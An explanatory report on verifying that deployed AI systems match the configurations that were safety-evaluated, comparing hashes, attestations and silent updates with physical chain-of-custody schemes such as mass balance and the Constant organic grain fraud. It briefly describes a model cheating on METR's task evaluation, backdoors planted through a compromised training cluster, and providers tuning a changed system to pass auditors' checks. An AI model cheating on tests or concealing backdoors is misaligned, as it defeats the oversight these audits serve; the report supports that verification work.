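# Provenance tracking for verifying that AI models and compute were safety-evaluated

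## What must be shown to say that a deployed AI system was safety-evaluated?

Provenance tracking means keeping records that link an AI system in use to the data and computing power that went into it, the people who changed it, and the tests it passed. One reason to keep such records is safety. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run safety evaluations before a release to test whether a model helps with harmful requests, has dangerous skills, or gives way when users try to trick it. They publish the results in system cards, documents that accompany the release, and customers, researchers and regulators rely on those results for months. How well the results apply to the system people use depends on what changed after the developer tested it.

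### A model tested in March and served in May

Suppose a laboratory tests a model in March and publishes a report. In April it fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further on new examples). In May it releases the model publicly under the same name, with a new system prompt (instructions the model receives before every conversation) and a new filter (a separate program that blocks dangerous requests or answers).

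The April work changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. A snapshot is one fixed version of the weights. A configuration is everything that shapes the served system's behaviour: the weights, system prompt, filters, tools, request routing, and inference settings such as how much randomness goes into each answer. By May the laboratory has both a new snapshot and a new configuration.

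The changes made in April affect some statements in the March report but not others. A dated observation, such as "the March snapshot refused 970 of 1,000 harmful requests", remains true. But a reader in May wants to know about the current product, and all the changes matter to the claim that "the model refuses harmful requests". Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and a new prompt can raise or lower the refusal rate. If the testers switched off every safeguard and the model still could not plan a cyberattack, the new filter does not affect that finding, because a filter adds no skill. The April training, however, might have added some. Any figure for how much the old filter caught no longer applies to the product. A statement that personal information was removed from the training data remains true of the data used up to March but does not cover April's.

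A model's safety results can depend on the system prompt it is deployed with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 96.34% of harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 98.54% with a near-final version of the prompt used on Anthropic's own website. In child-safety tests that ran over several turns of conversation, the share of appropriate responses rose from 86% to 99%. The website figures come only from runs in which the model reasoned before answering, while the others mix runs with and without reasoning, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. The gap is still large for a single model, and the 86% is the more relevant figure for a company that builds its own product on the model without that prompt. Anthropic urges such companies to add comparable safeguards where users may include children or bad actors.

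The same card contains a real example of the April problem. Anthropic tested how well its cyber safeguards resist attack on an earlier snapshot, and judged the results representative of the final model because its safeguards "generally operate equivalently across model snapshots". A laboratory can legitimately link the system it tested to the one it deployed by showing that they are the same, or by arguing that the differences do not matter. But that argument needs its own evidence, and an outsider without both snapshots cannot repeat the comparison.

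Outside testers often have little choice but to evaluate a pre-release snapshot, or checkpoint, of a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, records that the UK's AI Security Institute received an early checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. It also records that SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, examined two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026. In a write-up of one such evaluation, SecureBio accurately labels its scores as belonging to "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2", but doesn't explain how that checkpoint relates to the released model.

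### Two assertions inside one claim

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) divides the claim that a system has some property, such as refusing a class of harmful requests, into two assertions. The substantive assertion is that testers examined some configuration and found that it had the property. The referential assertion is that the system people now reach under the same name is that configuration. Either can fail while the other holds. A laboratory might test a system well in March but serve a different configuration under the same name in May. It might also keep the tested configuration unchanged when the test itself was worthless.

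They define the referential half in three steps, starting from a set of identifiers (such as product names and version numbers) and a set of configurations. A *resolution* *r* is a rule that maps an identifier *i* to a configuration *r*(*i*), or to nothing, written ⊥. The resolution has *referential stability* for *i* over a context *C* if every observation within *C* leads to the same configuration; the context may be a stretch of time, a country, a population of users or some combination. A claim about *i*, meant for use in *C*, is *bound* if *r* is stable for *i* over *C* and *r*(*i*) is not ⊥. The second condition is needed because an identifier that never leads to a configuration also meets the definition of stability.

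In the example, let *i* be the product name, and write each configuration as a triple of weights, prompt and filter. The name refers to (*w*₁, *p*₁, *f*₁) in March and to (*w*₂, *p*₂, *f*₂) in May. It is therefore unstable over a context that runs from March to May, so the March claim is unbound, even if it was true of the system tested. If the laboratory had attached the claim to an identifier for (*w*₁, *p*₁, *f*₁), the claim would have stayed bound, and a reader in May could have established that it concerned a system no longer on offer.

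Without a stable identifier, later disputes are hard to settle. Someone who repeats the March test in May and gets a different result cannot tell whether the original claim was wrong, the method differed or the system had changed. Regulators face the same problem. The European Commission opened proceedings after reports emerged in December 2025 that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as the fix.

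Whether an evaluation claim still applies to a deployed system depends a good deal on how finely one distinguishes configurations. Ristea and Mavroudis include any component that may materially affect the evaluated behaviour, down to serving code and hardware, and they call a resolution unstable only when one identifier leads to *materially* different configurations. A new rack of servers might unbind a claim about exact reproducibility but need not unbind one about refusals. The definitions allow for this judgement about which changes are material, but do not specify how to make it.

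### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Ordinary software has good tools for the referential half. A hash is a short value computed from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, so in practice a hash identifies exactly one file. A digital signature shows that the holder of a given cryptographic key issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. An attestation is a statement about an artefact or a computation, signed by a person, an organisation or a piece of hardware.

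If the laboratory had printed the hash of the March weights in its report and signed the report, anyone with the May file could compute its hash and see that the two hashes differ. They could not tell from the hashes how much the weights had changed or whether the change affects safety, because altering one number and completely retraining the model both produce a new hash.

Most users never hold the model file and only exchange text with a service, so they need an attestation that the server loaded the right weights. Some processors can sign one themselves. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point to the hosting company Replicate, which already identifies each deployment by a hash of its content. An evaluator who records the hash can later check that the served artefact is bit-identical to the tested one. But among nine companies that serve their own models, they found none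 that lets an outsider trace a response to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it.

A hash of the weights alone can also fail to identify which system was evaluated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the two products share identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Mythos 5.1 relaxes for vetted users. A claim that the system blocks a particular biology request can therefore be true of Fable 5.1 but not of Mythos 5.1, even though their weights have the same hash. To address this, Anthropic states section by section which configuration it evaluated.

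Product names are even weaker evidence of which version was evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones scored at launch. Two cards can therefore give different scores for the same model name, and both scores can be correct.

### Models, data and compute

Records can track training datasets and compute as well as models. Compute is the processing work done on specialised chips, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). "Covered by evaluation" means something different for each of the three.

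Calling a model "safety-evaluated" most naturally means that testers examined this configuration or one shown to be equivalent for the purpose. For a dataset, the term could mean that someone screened every source against a stated standard, such as the absence of personal information or of instructions for making weapons. OpenAI reports that it filtered the training data for GPT-6 Astra, in part to reduce personal information. No test score can replace this kind of information about a model's inputs. For compute, the term could mean that every large job on a set of chips belonged to a declared project that was subject to the required tests. OpenAI describes a similar control on a small scale in its account of its internal controls, saying it paused workloads involving Astra models that did not comply with its new safeguards until it could bring them into compliance.

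Data and compute are inputs, and testing the finished model does not certify them. A model can pass every behavioural test after training on records that its developer had no right to use, because the tests only sample what the model does. Checking the inputs does not certify the model either, because a model can combine what it learns from screened documents into dangerous skills. Compute accounts and model tests are even weaker substitutes for each other. A complete account of one cluster shows where its FLOP went, but not how the resulting model behaves, and a good test result for that model does not show what a second cluster was doing. The laboratory in the example may have used very little compute in April, but even a small amount could have undone the refusals that it measured in March.

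### Drift and substitution

The laboratory in the example did not deceive anyone. Ristea and Mavroudis treat such cases as normal. Providers change weights, prompts, filters and routing for maintenance, safety and capacity management, and they may serve different configurations to different countries or test groups at once. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Abraham and Bucknall use the term *silent update* for a change that materially affects behaviour and that the provider does not disclose with a named version and date. A silent update need not be made in bad faith, and it can even make a system safer.

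Substitution occurs when a provider sells access to one model but serves another, usually to save money. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints (addresses at which a service answers requests), 11 (45.83%) failed a test that tries to recognise a model from its answers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a drop in accuracy shows that the endpoint does not reproduce the official service, but not why. They add that a match with another model supports the suspicion of a swap, but that such matching is probabilistic and does not establish the operator's intent.

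Drift and substitution need different remedies. An honest provider can address drift by publishing versions, dates and hashes, which readers can use because they trust the publisher. Such a record is not enough against substitution, because the provider's word is what is in doubt. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a case between the two, a concealed update, in which a provider changes its system and tunes the new one to answer an auditor's expected questions as the old one did, but does not consider this a substitution.

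Tests for substitution can also go wrong because honest hosts choose their own randomness settings and add their own system prompts, often without documenting either. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentProv* that added prompts can distort a model's text enough for an audit to accuse an honest provider of a swap. To allow for such differences, *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, compares a service with a range of legitimate set-ups of the claimed model instead of a single reference copy.

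Whether a deployed model is "the same model" that was evaluated depends on how identity is defined. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) defines it as model family plus size, so a model keeps its identity when its weights are stored at lower numerical precision. This definition is sensible for catching a host that swaps a large model for a small one. However, the laboratory's April fine-tuning also left family and size unchanged. An auditor could therefore truthfully confirm the model's identity in May, and a customer who concluded that the March safety results still applied would be mistaken.

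### A sound record of a poor test

Correct provenance does not show that the evaluation was good. The testing organisation METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was little doubt about which snapshot it was measuring. But its estimate of how long a software task the model could complete depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised the scores on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier runs, although it had tested the right model.

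A test can also run exactly as designed and still be a poor predictor of how a model behaves in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) argues that this may be true of the usual pre-release tests, which developers fill with deliberately difficult or adversarial prompts. It proposes taking the openings of recent real conversations, removing identifying details, and having the unreleased model write the next reply.

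Readers often lack the information to judge a safety evaluation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for one on longer biological-risk questions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Tests also have versions, and both reports used an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, with slightly different questions from the final one. A record of an evaluation therefore needs to identify the exact version of the test as well as the model.

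## How do chain-of-custody schemes work for physical goods?

A chain of custody links the goods that certifiers inspect to the products that customers receive. For example, wheat inspected at a farm passes through a silo, a mill and a bakery before a shopper buys it as bread, and it may mix with grain from other farms on the way. Schemes differ in how much mixing they allow.

### Six custody models

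Most schemes use one of six custody models. ISEAL, an association of organisations that run sustainability standards, defines them for certified material in its *Chain of Custody Models and Definitions Guidance* (2025). The table follows the summary of these definitions in UNTP's *Chain of Custody and Mass Balance*, part of a draft United Nations specification for digital product records.

| Model | What may be mixed | What the claim rests on |
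|---|---|---|
| Identity preservation | Nothing: material from a single source stays separate throughout | The specific source |
| Segregation | Certified material from several sources, but never with uncertified material | The whole output being certified, though its individual origin is lost |
| Controlled blending | Certified and uncertified material, in a known and fixed proportion | That proportion, tracked through production |
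| Mass balance | Certified and uncertified material, freely | Accounts that compare the certified volume bought with the volume sold as certified |
| Controlled mass balance | As in mass balance, but every input must meet a baseline requirement | The baseline for all the material, plus volume accounts for the further attribute |
| Book and claim | No restriction, because certificates trade separately from the goods | Ownership of the certificates |

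Under identity preservation or segregation, a shopper who buys an organic loaf gets organic flour. Under controlled blending, she gets a known share of organic flour. Under mass balance, her loaf may contain any share, including none, and only the mill's accounts link her money to organic farming.

Controlled mass balance sets a minimum requirement for every input. ISEAL's *What do we mean by Chain of Custody?* (2025) describes it as a variation in which all inputs, certified or not, have specific attributes, most commonly compliance with a standard. A mill might refuse any wheat from illegally cleared land and use volume accounts only for the organic share. Every loaf would then meet the land rule, even if it contained no organic wheat.

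Book and claim lets producers sell certificates separately from the physical goods. An organic farm could sell its wheat locally as ordinary wheat and sell a certificate for the same tonnage to a bakery on another continent. The bakery uses conventional flour and cancels, or "retires", the certificate so that nobody can use it again. Electricity buyers rely on this arrangement because nobody can trace the current in a socket to a particular wind farm.

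The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a more general standard on the same subject, ISO 22095, *Chain of custody* (2020). It refers to "specified characteristics" instead of certification, so a scheme can use it to track any property of a product or its production. It has five models and does not list controlled mass balance separately. It applies to materials and products but not to services as final outputs. ISO cautions that a chain of custody cannot support a product claim on its own, because it does not specify how the product was made. In January 2026, ISO added Part 2, on mass balance, and Part 3, on book and claim.

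ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), Part 3, notes that book and claim is unsuitable for some purposes, such as tracing the safety characteristics of food or medicines. A certificate for a clean tablet elsewhere does not protect a patient who swallows a contaminated one. Likewise, a safety certificate for one AI model would not protect someone using a different, unsafe model.

A factory can use several chain-of-custody models at once, because each model applies to a particular claim rather than to the whole site. UNTP gives the example of a fabric manufacturer that keeps organic cotton on a separate production line, so its organic claim uses segregation. But the organic bales come from farms with different water use and energy sources, so its water and carbon claims for the same roll of fabric use mass balance.

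### One mill, two ways of counting

Suppose a mill buys 40 tonnes of organic wheat and 60 tonnes of conventional wheat and grinds them together. If we ignore milling losses for now, it has 100 tonnes of mixed flour. Part 2 of ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) gives the mill two ways to base claims about the flour on the wheat it bought.

Under the rolling average percentage method, the mill claims 40% organic content for all 100 tonnes of flour. The figure is an average of inputs over a moving period, so a bag filled on a particular day may contain more or less than 40%.

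Under the credit method, the mill records 40 tonnes of credits in an account when the organic wheat arrives, and later assigns them to whichever flour it chooses. It can sell 40 tonnes as fully organic and 60 tonnes with no claim, although every bag holds the same mixture. The mill would claim the same total amount of organic wheat if it labelled all 100 tonnes as 40% organic, but then every customer would receive the same claim.

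In practice, wheat loses weight during milling. ISO accounts for this with a conversion factor, or yield, which is the quantity of output that a given quantity of input can produce. At a yield of 80%, the mill's 100 tonnes of wheat become 80 tonnes of flour. Under the rolling average method, the mill can still claim 40% organic content, but only for 80 tonnes. Under the credit method, it can sell 0.8 × 40 = 32 tonnes as organic and must sell the other 48 without a claim. If it ignored the yield and sold 40 tonnes as organic, it would have no organic wheat to account for 8 of them.

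The general rule for the credit method is

*C*ₒᵤₜ ≤ *y* × *C*ᵢₙ + *B*

where *C*ₒᵤₜ is the quantity sold as certified, *y* is the yield, *C*ᵢₙ is the certified quantity bought, and *B* is the stock of unused credits from earlier periods, measured in tonnes of flour. Suppose the mill sells only 25 of its 32 tonnes as organic. It carries 7 tonnes of credits forward. If it then buys 10 tonnes of organic wheat in the next period, it can sell 0.8 × 10 + 7 = 15 tonnes of organic flour. ISO permits this as long as the credits remain valid, and requires the account to stand at zero or more when each balancing period ends. The rolling average method has no such account. The mill must assign the whole organic share within the claim period, so *B* is always zero.

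The main difference between mass balance and book and claim is that, under ISO's mass balance rules, one organisation cannot sell credits to another without the goods. The distinction is less clear within a single organisation, because a company may, under certain conditions, move credits between its own sites even if they have no physical link. A company with two mills could then put an organic claim on flour from the mill that never received organic wheat.

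The wheat example only illustrates the arithmetic. Dallmier testified to the Senate's agriculture committee that organic grain in the United States depends on identity preservation. A mill there that sold such a mixture as organic would be breaking the law.

### What a balanced ledger can reveal

Mass balance is easily confused with volume reconciliation. Mass balance is a custody model that allows physical mixing, so the claim depends entirely on the accounts. Volume reconciliation is a check that applies to every custody model except book and claim. UNTP defines it as checking that a site's declared outputs are consistent with its declared inputs, after allowing for waste, losses and changes in stock. Suppose the mill stops mixing and grinds its 40 tonnes of organic wheat on a separate line. If it sells 45 tonnes of organic flour from that line, it fails the check, even though the two kinds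 of wheat were never mixed.

An auditor checks that the mill's opening stock of organic flour, plus what it produces, minus what it sells, equals its closing stock. If the mill starts with 5 tonnes, produces 32 and sells 30, it should have 7 tonnes left, which the auditor can weigh.

Comparing a seller's declared purchases and sales of certified goods works well against volume inflation, which means selling more material as certified than the certified inputs support. Sellers commonly inflate volumes by buying a small quantity of certified goods and reusing the paperwork for a much larger quantity. Because the seller has declared both volumes, an auditor can find the mismatch.

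Checking that recorded quantities add up works badly against substitution, in which someone introduces ineligible material without declaring it. Suppose a farmer delivers 40 tonnes of "organic" wheat to the segregated mill, but 15 tonnes come from a field he sprayed with weedkiller. The farmer records 40 tonnes sold, the mill records 40 tonnes bought and 32 tonnes of flour produced, and every sum is correct. To catch him, someone would have to compare his deliveries with what his fields could plausibly yield, or test the grain.

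A laboratory test that confirms a fabric is 100% cotton doesn't show whether the cotton is organic. Organic status depends on how the farmer grew the crop, and Dallmier pointed out that chemical tests are poorly suited to verifying it. Proving that nothing undeclared entered a factory is harder still, because an auditor would need to see all its purchases, stocks and yields, which companies treat as commercial secrets. Under UNTP, the factory shows these records to at least one trusted independent party, which issues an attestation that customers can check without seeing the records themselves.

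### Signatures from both sides and national statistics

Reconciliation depends on accurate figures. If only the mill records its purchases, it can enter whatever numbers make the totals balance. UNTP therefore recommends that both parties sign each transfer, and calls this the cheapest control available. The farmer signs for 40 tonnes sent, the mill signs for 40 tonnes received, and both records carry the same shipment identifier. To invent a purchase, the mill would then need a farmer willing to lie, and that farmer's own books would still have to balance against the rest of his sales.

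The shared identifier also helps with confidentiality. The two parties can hash it with a value only they know. An auditor who holds both records can then match them, but someone with only one record cannot identify the other party.

Two-sided signing still leaves gaps. A supplier outside the scheme signs nothing, so purchases from that supplier can go unrecorded. A mill could also sign one version of a record for its auditor and a contradictory one for a customer. UNTP suggests adding random physical inspections and signatures from people with no stake in the claim, such as weighbridge operators who sign for the weight of each truck.

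If a thousand mills each over-claim by 2% without colluding, each may pass its audit because its own books balance. To detect this, UNTP proposes adding up everything recorded under a scheme and comparing the total with production, trade or customs statistics from other institutions. If the scheme records more organic wheat than a country grew or imported, someone has over-claimed. The mills cannot easily hide this, because they would have to corrupt statistics that a different body compiled for a different purpose.

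A total below national production, however, is weak evidence that a scheme has no over-claiming. If a scheme covers half of a country's organic wheat, an over-claim of 2% raises its recorded share from 50% to 51%, which nobody would notice. The comparison becomes more sensitive as coverage grows, so UNTP favours covering one commodity in one country thoroughly before expanding to others.

### The Constant grain fraud

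Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain broker, ran what prosecutors described as the largest organic fraud in US history. *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, 2019) reports that he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017 and falsely marketed over 90% of it as organic. The scheme involved at least $142 million in sales, and a judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison.

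Constant told customers that the grain came from his own certified fields in Nebraska and Missouri. He later admitted that he had bought some of it from other growers, that some came from certified fields sprayed with unauthorised chemicals, and that some was a mix of organic and non-organic grain. In a related case, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) attributed the significant majority of the roughly $140 million loss to the grain he had bought from other growers.

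Substituting that grain also inflated his volumes beyond what his certified land could support, so an auditor who compared his sales with a plausible harvest from that land might have caught much of the fraud. According to Modern Farmer's *Will lessons be learned from the story of Randy Constant?*, the inspections were irregular and incomplete, and inspectors could look at a small working organic farm whose crop he later mixed with far more conventional grain. The sprayed fields would have been harder to catch by comparing volumes, because spraying does not make a harvest implausibly large.

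The other controls might not have stopped Constant either. Three Nebraska farmers who supplied him admitted they knew their non-organic grain was being sold as organic, so they and Constant could have signed for every load with accurate weights. In 2016 his sales equalled about 7% of the comparable organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the United States. These shares were enormous for one seller but far below the national total, so a check against that total would have flagged them only if other sellers' recorded volumes had accounted for the rest.

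Accounts differ on how the fraud came to light. The U.S. Attorney's Office credits the Department of Agriculture's inspector general and the FBI, but does not explain what prompted them to investigate. KCUR's *Missouri Farmer Pleads Guilty To $140 Million Organic Grain Fraud Scheme* cites Mark Kastel, who follows the organic industry, as saying the fraud ended only when buyers found the grain tested positive for genetically modified (GM) crops. Modern Farmer relays a report that the farmer was caught only because others in the industry reported him. These two explanations could both be true, and neither involves a check of his volumes.

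The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Major newspaper cites Organic & Non-GMO Report as first media outlet* recounts an earlier warning, a 2007 dispute over a rail car of supposedly organic soybeans. A laboratory suspected that someone had mixed in GM beans. Constant, who had signed the shipping document, denied wrongdoing. The buyer lost $100,000. Nevada's organic certifier investigated without result, and nobody pursued the laboratory's suspicion further.

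A GM test also catches only some kinds of false organic grain. *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa, describes a farmer who received 33 months in prison after selling grain as organic when he had broken the rules for growing it, chiefly by planting treated seed. Such fraud can leave both the grain volumes and the GM test results looking normal.

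### Why schemes allow mixing, and what the labels conceal

Keeping certified goods separate makes a claim easier to trust, but it costs money. Supporters of mass balance argue that in long agricultural supply chains, separate storage and transport can be complicated and expensive, and may use up money that could have gone into improving the farms (Straub, Fraser and colleagues, 2026, *Market instruments explained*, NewClimate Institute briefing).

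Supporters also argue that mass balance helps producers pay for improvements. For example, a steelmaker might install one cleaner plant beside its old furnaces and feed the output of both into the same production line. Its average emissions per tonne of steel fall only slightly, and few customers will pay extra for that. If mass balance lets it assign the cleaner plant's emissions to a matching portion of its steel, it can charge a premium for that portion and use the money to replace the next furnace.

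Book and claim can help when goods cannot reach the people willing to pay for them. Few airports have sustainable aviation fuel, and shipping it to the rest would add cost and emissions. With certificates, a distant company can pay for fuel that someone else's aircraft burns. Straub and colleagues accept this rationale and disagree that book and claim is simply a weaker form of mass balance. But they would limit it to cases where the technology is scarce and compatible with net-zero emissions, or where tracing is infeasible. They cite renewable electricity certificates, where short-term purchases have not reliably led to new supply.

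Selling certificates separately from the goods can cause double counting, which is hard to solve. Suppose a technology company buys the certificates for a batch of low-emission steel, while a machinery maker in another country receives the steel itself. If the machinery maker reports the steel's true emissions, both companies claim the same reduction. If it reports a higher figure to avoid this, it misstates the emissions of its own materials.

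Their main criticism of mass balance is that the name covers very different practices. A scheme's rules must specify which inputs may enter, over what period the books must balance, and across how many sites. They must also specify how to group products, how to divide the benefit between and within groups, and whether to attach the result to the goods or issue a tradable certificate. Each choice affects how meaningful the claim is. For example, a company that can pool results across all its sites can clean up only the one where doing so costs least, then advertise the improvement for all of them.

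Straub and colleagues worry most about a practice they call stacked attribution. Suppose a steelmaker produces ten tonnes of steel, each with 10% lower emissions than before. It can assign all ten reductions to one tonne and advertise that tonne as zero-emission steel, although it never made any steel with more than a 10% reduction. Their real example is Kobe Steel, which advertises a steel with a 100% reduction in carbon dioxide on a mass-balance basis but still makes it by a coal-based process with a partial substitution of cleaner iron. Stacking requires a property that comes in degrees, so the mill in the earlier example could not do this with organic wheat, because wheat is either organic or not.

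Straub and colleagues argue that ISO's two methods are too broad to separate these cases. The credit method could cover both the steelmaker that sells the real output of a cleaner plant and the one that combines small reductions and assigns them to a product that could not exist. ISO provides a system of designations that schemes can use to specify their design choices, but using it is optional. UNTP requires a claim to state which of the six models it uses, but that would not distinguish the two steelmakers either.

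Some rule-makers have started to distinguish between types of mass balance. Straub and colleagues note that, under an April 2026 update to the EU's rules on deforestation, companies can use only certain types to show that their goods are deforestation-free. AFi's *Uses of Certification in Responsible Sourcing* (2025), a working draft on how companies should use certificates, divides schemes by whether they physically separate materials with the relevant attributes. It groups some, but not all, controlled mass balance systems with segregation.

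## What changes when the certified thing is a digital file?

In *Certification Systems for Machine Learning*, Matus and Veale (2022) argue that AI certification should build on sustainability schemes because the two fields are similar. Both involve credence properties, which are qualities that buyers find hard to observe, such as how a farmer grew the wheat in a loaf. Matus and Veale's AI examples include how a developer collected its data and how much carbon it emitted while training a model. They also find that the two fields have similar supply chains, with many firms each adding a part and large inequalities between the centre and the edge.

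In their preprint, Matus and Veale (2021) object to modelling AI certification on networking standards, such as those of the engineers' association IEEE. They conclude that such standards are likely to fail for credence properties, which buyers cannot check even after using a product. Manufacturers follow a Wi-Fi standard because a device that ignores it cannot connect. But a chatbot built on badly sourced data runs as well as any other, so its developer does not face the same pressure to comply.

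*AI Certification* (2021) lists safety against rare threats as a credence property, alongside fairness and privacy, so the comparison extends to safety. But the custody models in sustainability schemes are for physical goods that people can weigh, whereas an AI model's parameters are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy.

### Copying breaks the volume accounts

Volume accounts work for physical goods because a sale reduces the seller's stock. A mill that sells 30 tonnes of flour has 30 tonnes less, but a laboratory that sends its model weights to 30 customers still has them. The laboratory could balance its books by recording 30 new copies as production, but it could do the same for 30 million, because copying is almost free and uses up none of the original. Volume accounts therefore cannot expose a false count of copies.

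Copying also makes volume inflation harmless. If the laboratory tests one copy of its weights and serves ten thousand identical ones, it has still tested what it serves. But any number of copies is plausible, so auditors lose the kind of clue that Randy Constant's implausibly large grain sales offered.

The laboratory could still serve an untested file under the tested file's name. Such a substitution is easier to catch than one involving grain, at least for anyone who holds the served file and can check its hash.

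Compute behaves more like wheat than a digital file does. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes data, algorithms and trained models as non-rivalrous (one person's use leaves no less for anyone else), but describes compute as detectable, quantifiable and excludable (its owner can keep others from using it). An hour of a chip's full capacity spent on one job is not available for another, so an auditor can compare the declared work with what the chips could have done.

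### The same file and the same behaviour

Unlike a tonne of wheat, a digital file has an exact identity that an inspector can check quickly by computing its hash. The time this takes becomes noticeable only when someone computes hashes constantly. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could audit every step. The team hashed the model's training state at each step, which took about six seconds, largely because they first had to move the data off the chips. Over 80,957 steps, that adds up to more than five days, far longer than it takes to hash a finished model once.

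However, comparing hashes is a poor way to tell whether two models behave alike. Suppose a model stores each weight as a 32-bit number. Flipping the last bit of one weight changes it by at most about one part in eight million, and the effect would almost certainly be negligible among billions of weights. Flipping the top bit of the same weight's exponent, which sets its scale, can multiply it by about 10³⁸ and could ruin the model. A short fine-tune may change each weight only slightly and still remove a model's refusals.

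Converting a model from one storage format to another changes the file's hash, even though every weight stays the same. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, suggest separating such repeatable steps from training. An auditor could then rerun the conversion on the tested file and check that it produces the served one. They also count quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, as repeatable. Rerunning it would show where the smaller file came from, but quantisation can reduce accuracy, so the original test results might not apply.

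The same file can also give different answers, because computers round as they add. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, split long sums into parts, and different GPUs can combine those parts in different orders. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that identical weights, prompts and software can produce different outputs on different types of GPU. This can happen even when the model always chooses its most likely next word.

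Outputs can also depend on how many users' requests a server processes together. Hatta reports in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) that the company Thinking Machines Lab removed this effect and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model, but lost about 61.5% of the system's throughput. The team behind SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the loss to about 34%. That is still a large loss, so someone who repeats a refusal test should expect small differences even if the provider has changed nothing.

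### Safety does not come in shares

Organic wheat from two farms is still organic after a mill mixes it, but evaluations of two AI components don't necessarily cover the two combined. Developers often customise a model with an adapter, a small file of extra weights trained to work with one exact base model. Suppose a company takes an adapter tested with one base model and loads it onto another that has also passed its tests. Both files have genuine test reports, but nobody has tested the combination. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the behaviour of such a mismatched pair as undefined.

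For flour, "40% certified" would mean that 40% of the wheat that went in was certified. It is hard to say what "40% evaluated" would mean for a model, because safety tests apply to a whole configuration, not to a share of the weights. A model that passes 40% of its tests has a poor score, but testers have evaluated all of it.

Merging is the closest equivalent to blending flour. A developer combines several models, for example by taking a weighted average of their parameters. Merging a tested model at 40% with an untested one at 60% produces a new model, and the tests on the first do not establish that the new one is safe.

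A percentage has a clearer meaning for traffic. If a service sends 40% of requests at random to a tested snapshot and the rest to an untested one, it could truthfully say that an evaluated model handles 40% of requests. But this split would offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. The chance of reaching the untested snapshot at least once in *n* requests is 1 − 0.4ⁿ, which is 60% for one request and 99% for five. The credit method would be even more misleading, because the provider could credit all the "evaluated" requests to its best customers while giving everyone the same mixture.

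A certificate can still have grades. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes a building certification scheme that gives partial credit for energy, water, materials and other criteria, and awards certificates at four levels. Each level reflects the building's overall performance, and an AI certificate could also give an overall grade. But adding up scores is riskier for safety, because excellent privacy protection does not compensate for helping someone make a weapon. Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, warn that certifying one area can give a false impression of the rest. For example, a company might score highly for its labour practices while harming the environment.

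### Why a hash does not show how a model was made

Some safety claims are about how a developer trained a model, such as a claim that nobody planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger later. Programmers can check ordinary software for such tampering with a reproducible build. An independent programmer compiles the published source code and should get the same program that the developer distributed, bit for bit. If the hashes of the two programs differ, something is wrong.

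This check usually fails for AI models because training is hard to repeat exactly. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so small rounding differences build up. Donaghy and colleagues point out that different kinds of chip also draw different random numbers from the same seed, and that changing the number of processors normally changes the order of the training data. According to Hatta, even someone who rebuilt a model from every component in the most open tier of the Model Openness Framework, a scheme for grading releases, could not be sure of getting identical weights. That tier covers 17 components, including the raw training data.

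Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and plants a backdoor. The cluster signs its records as usual, so the model comes with a valid hash and signatures. An honest rerun elsewhere would produce different weights anyway, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. Buyers therefore have to trust both whoever signed the records and the security of the machines those records describe.

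Some researchers think people exaggerate how hard it is to repeat training. Hatta cites the Software Engineering Institute, which argues that with careful control of random seeds and parallel processing, repeating training becomes a set of well-understood engineering problems. He also cites a 2022 study in which Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one.

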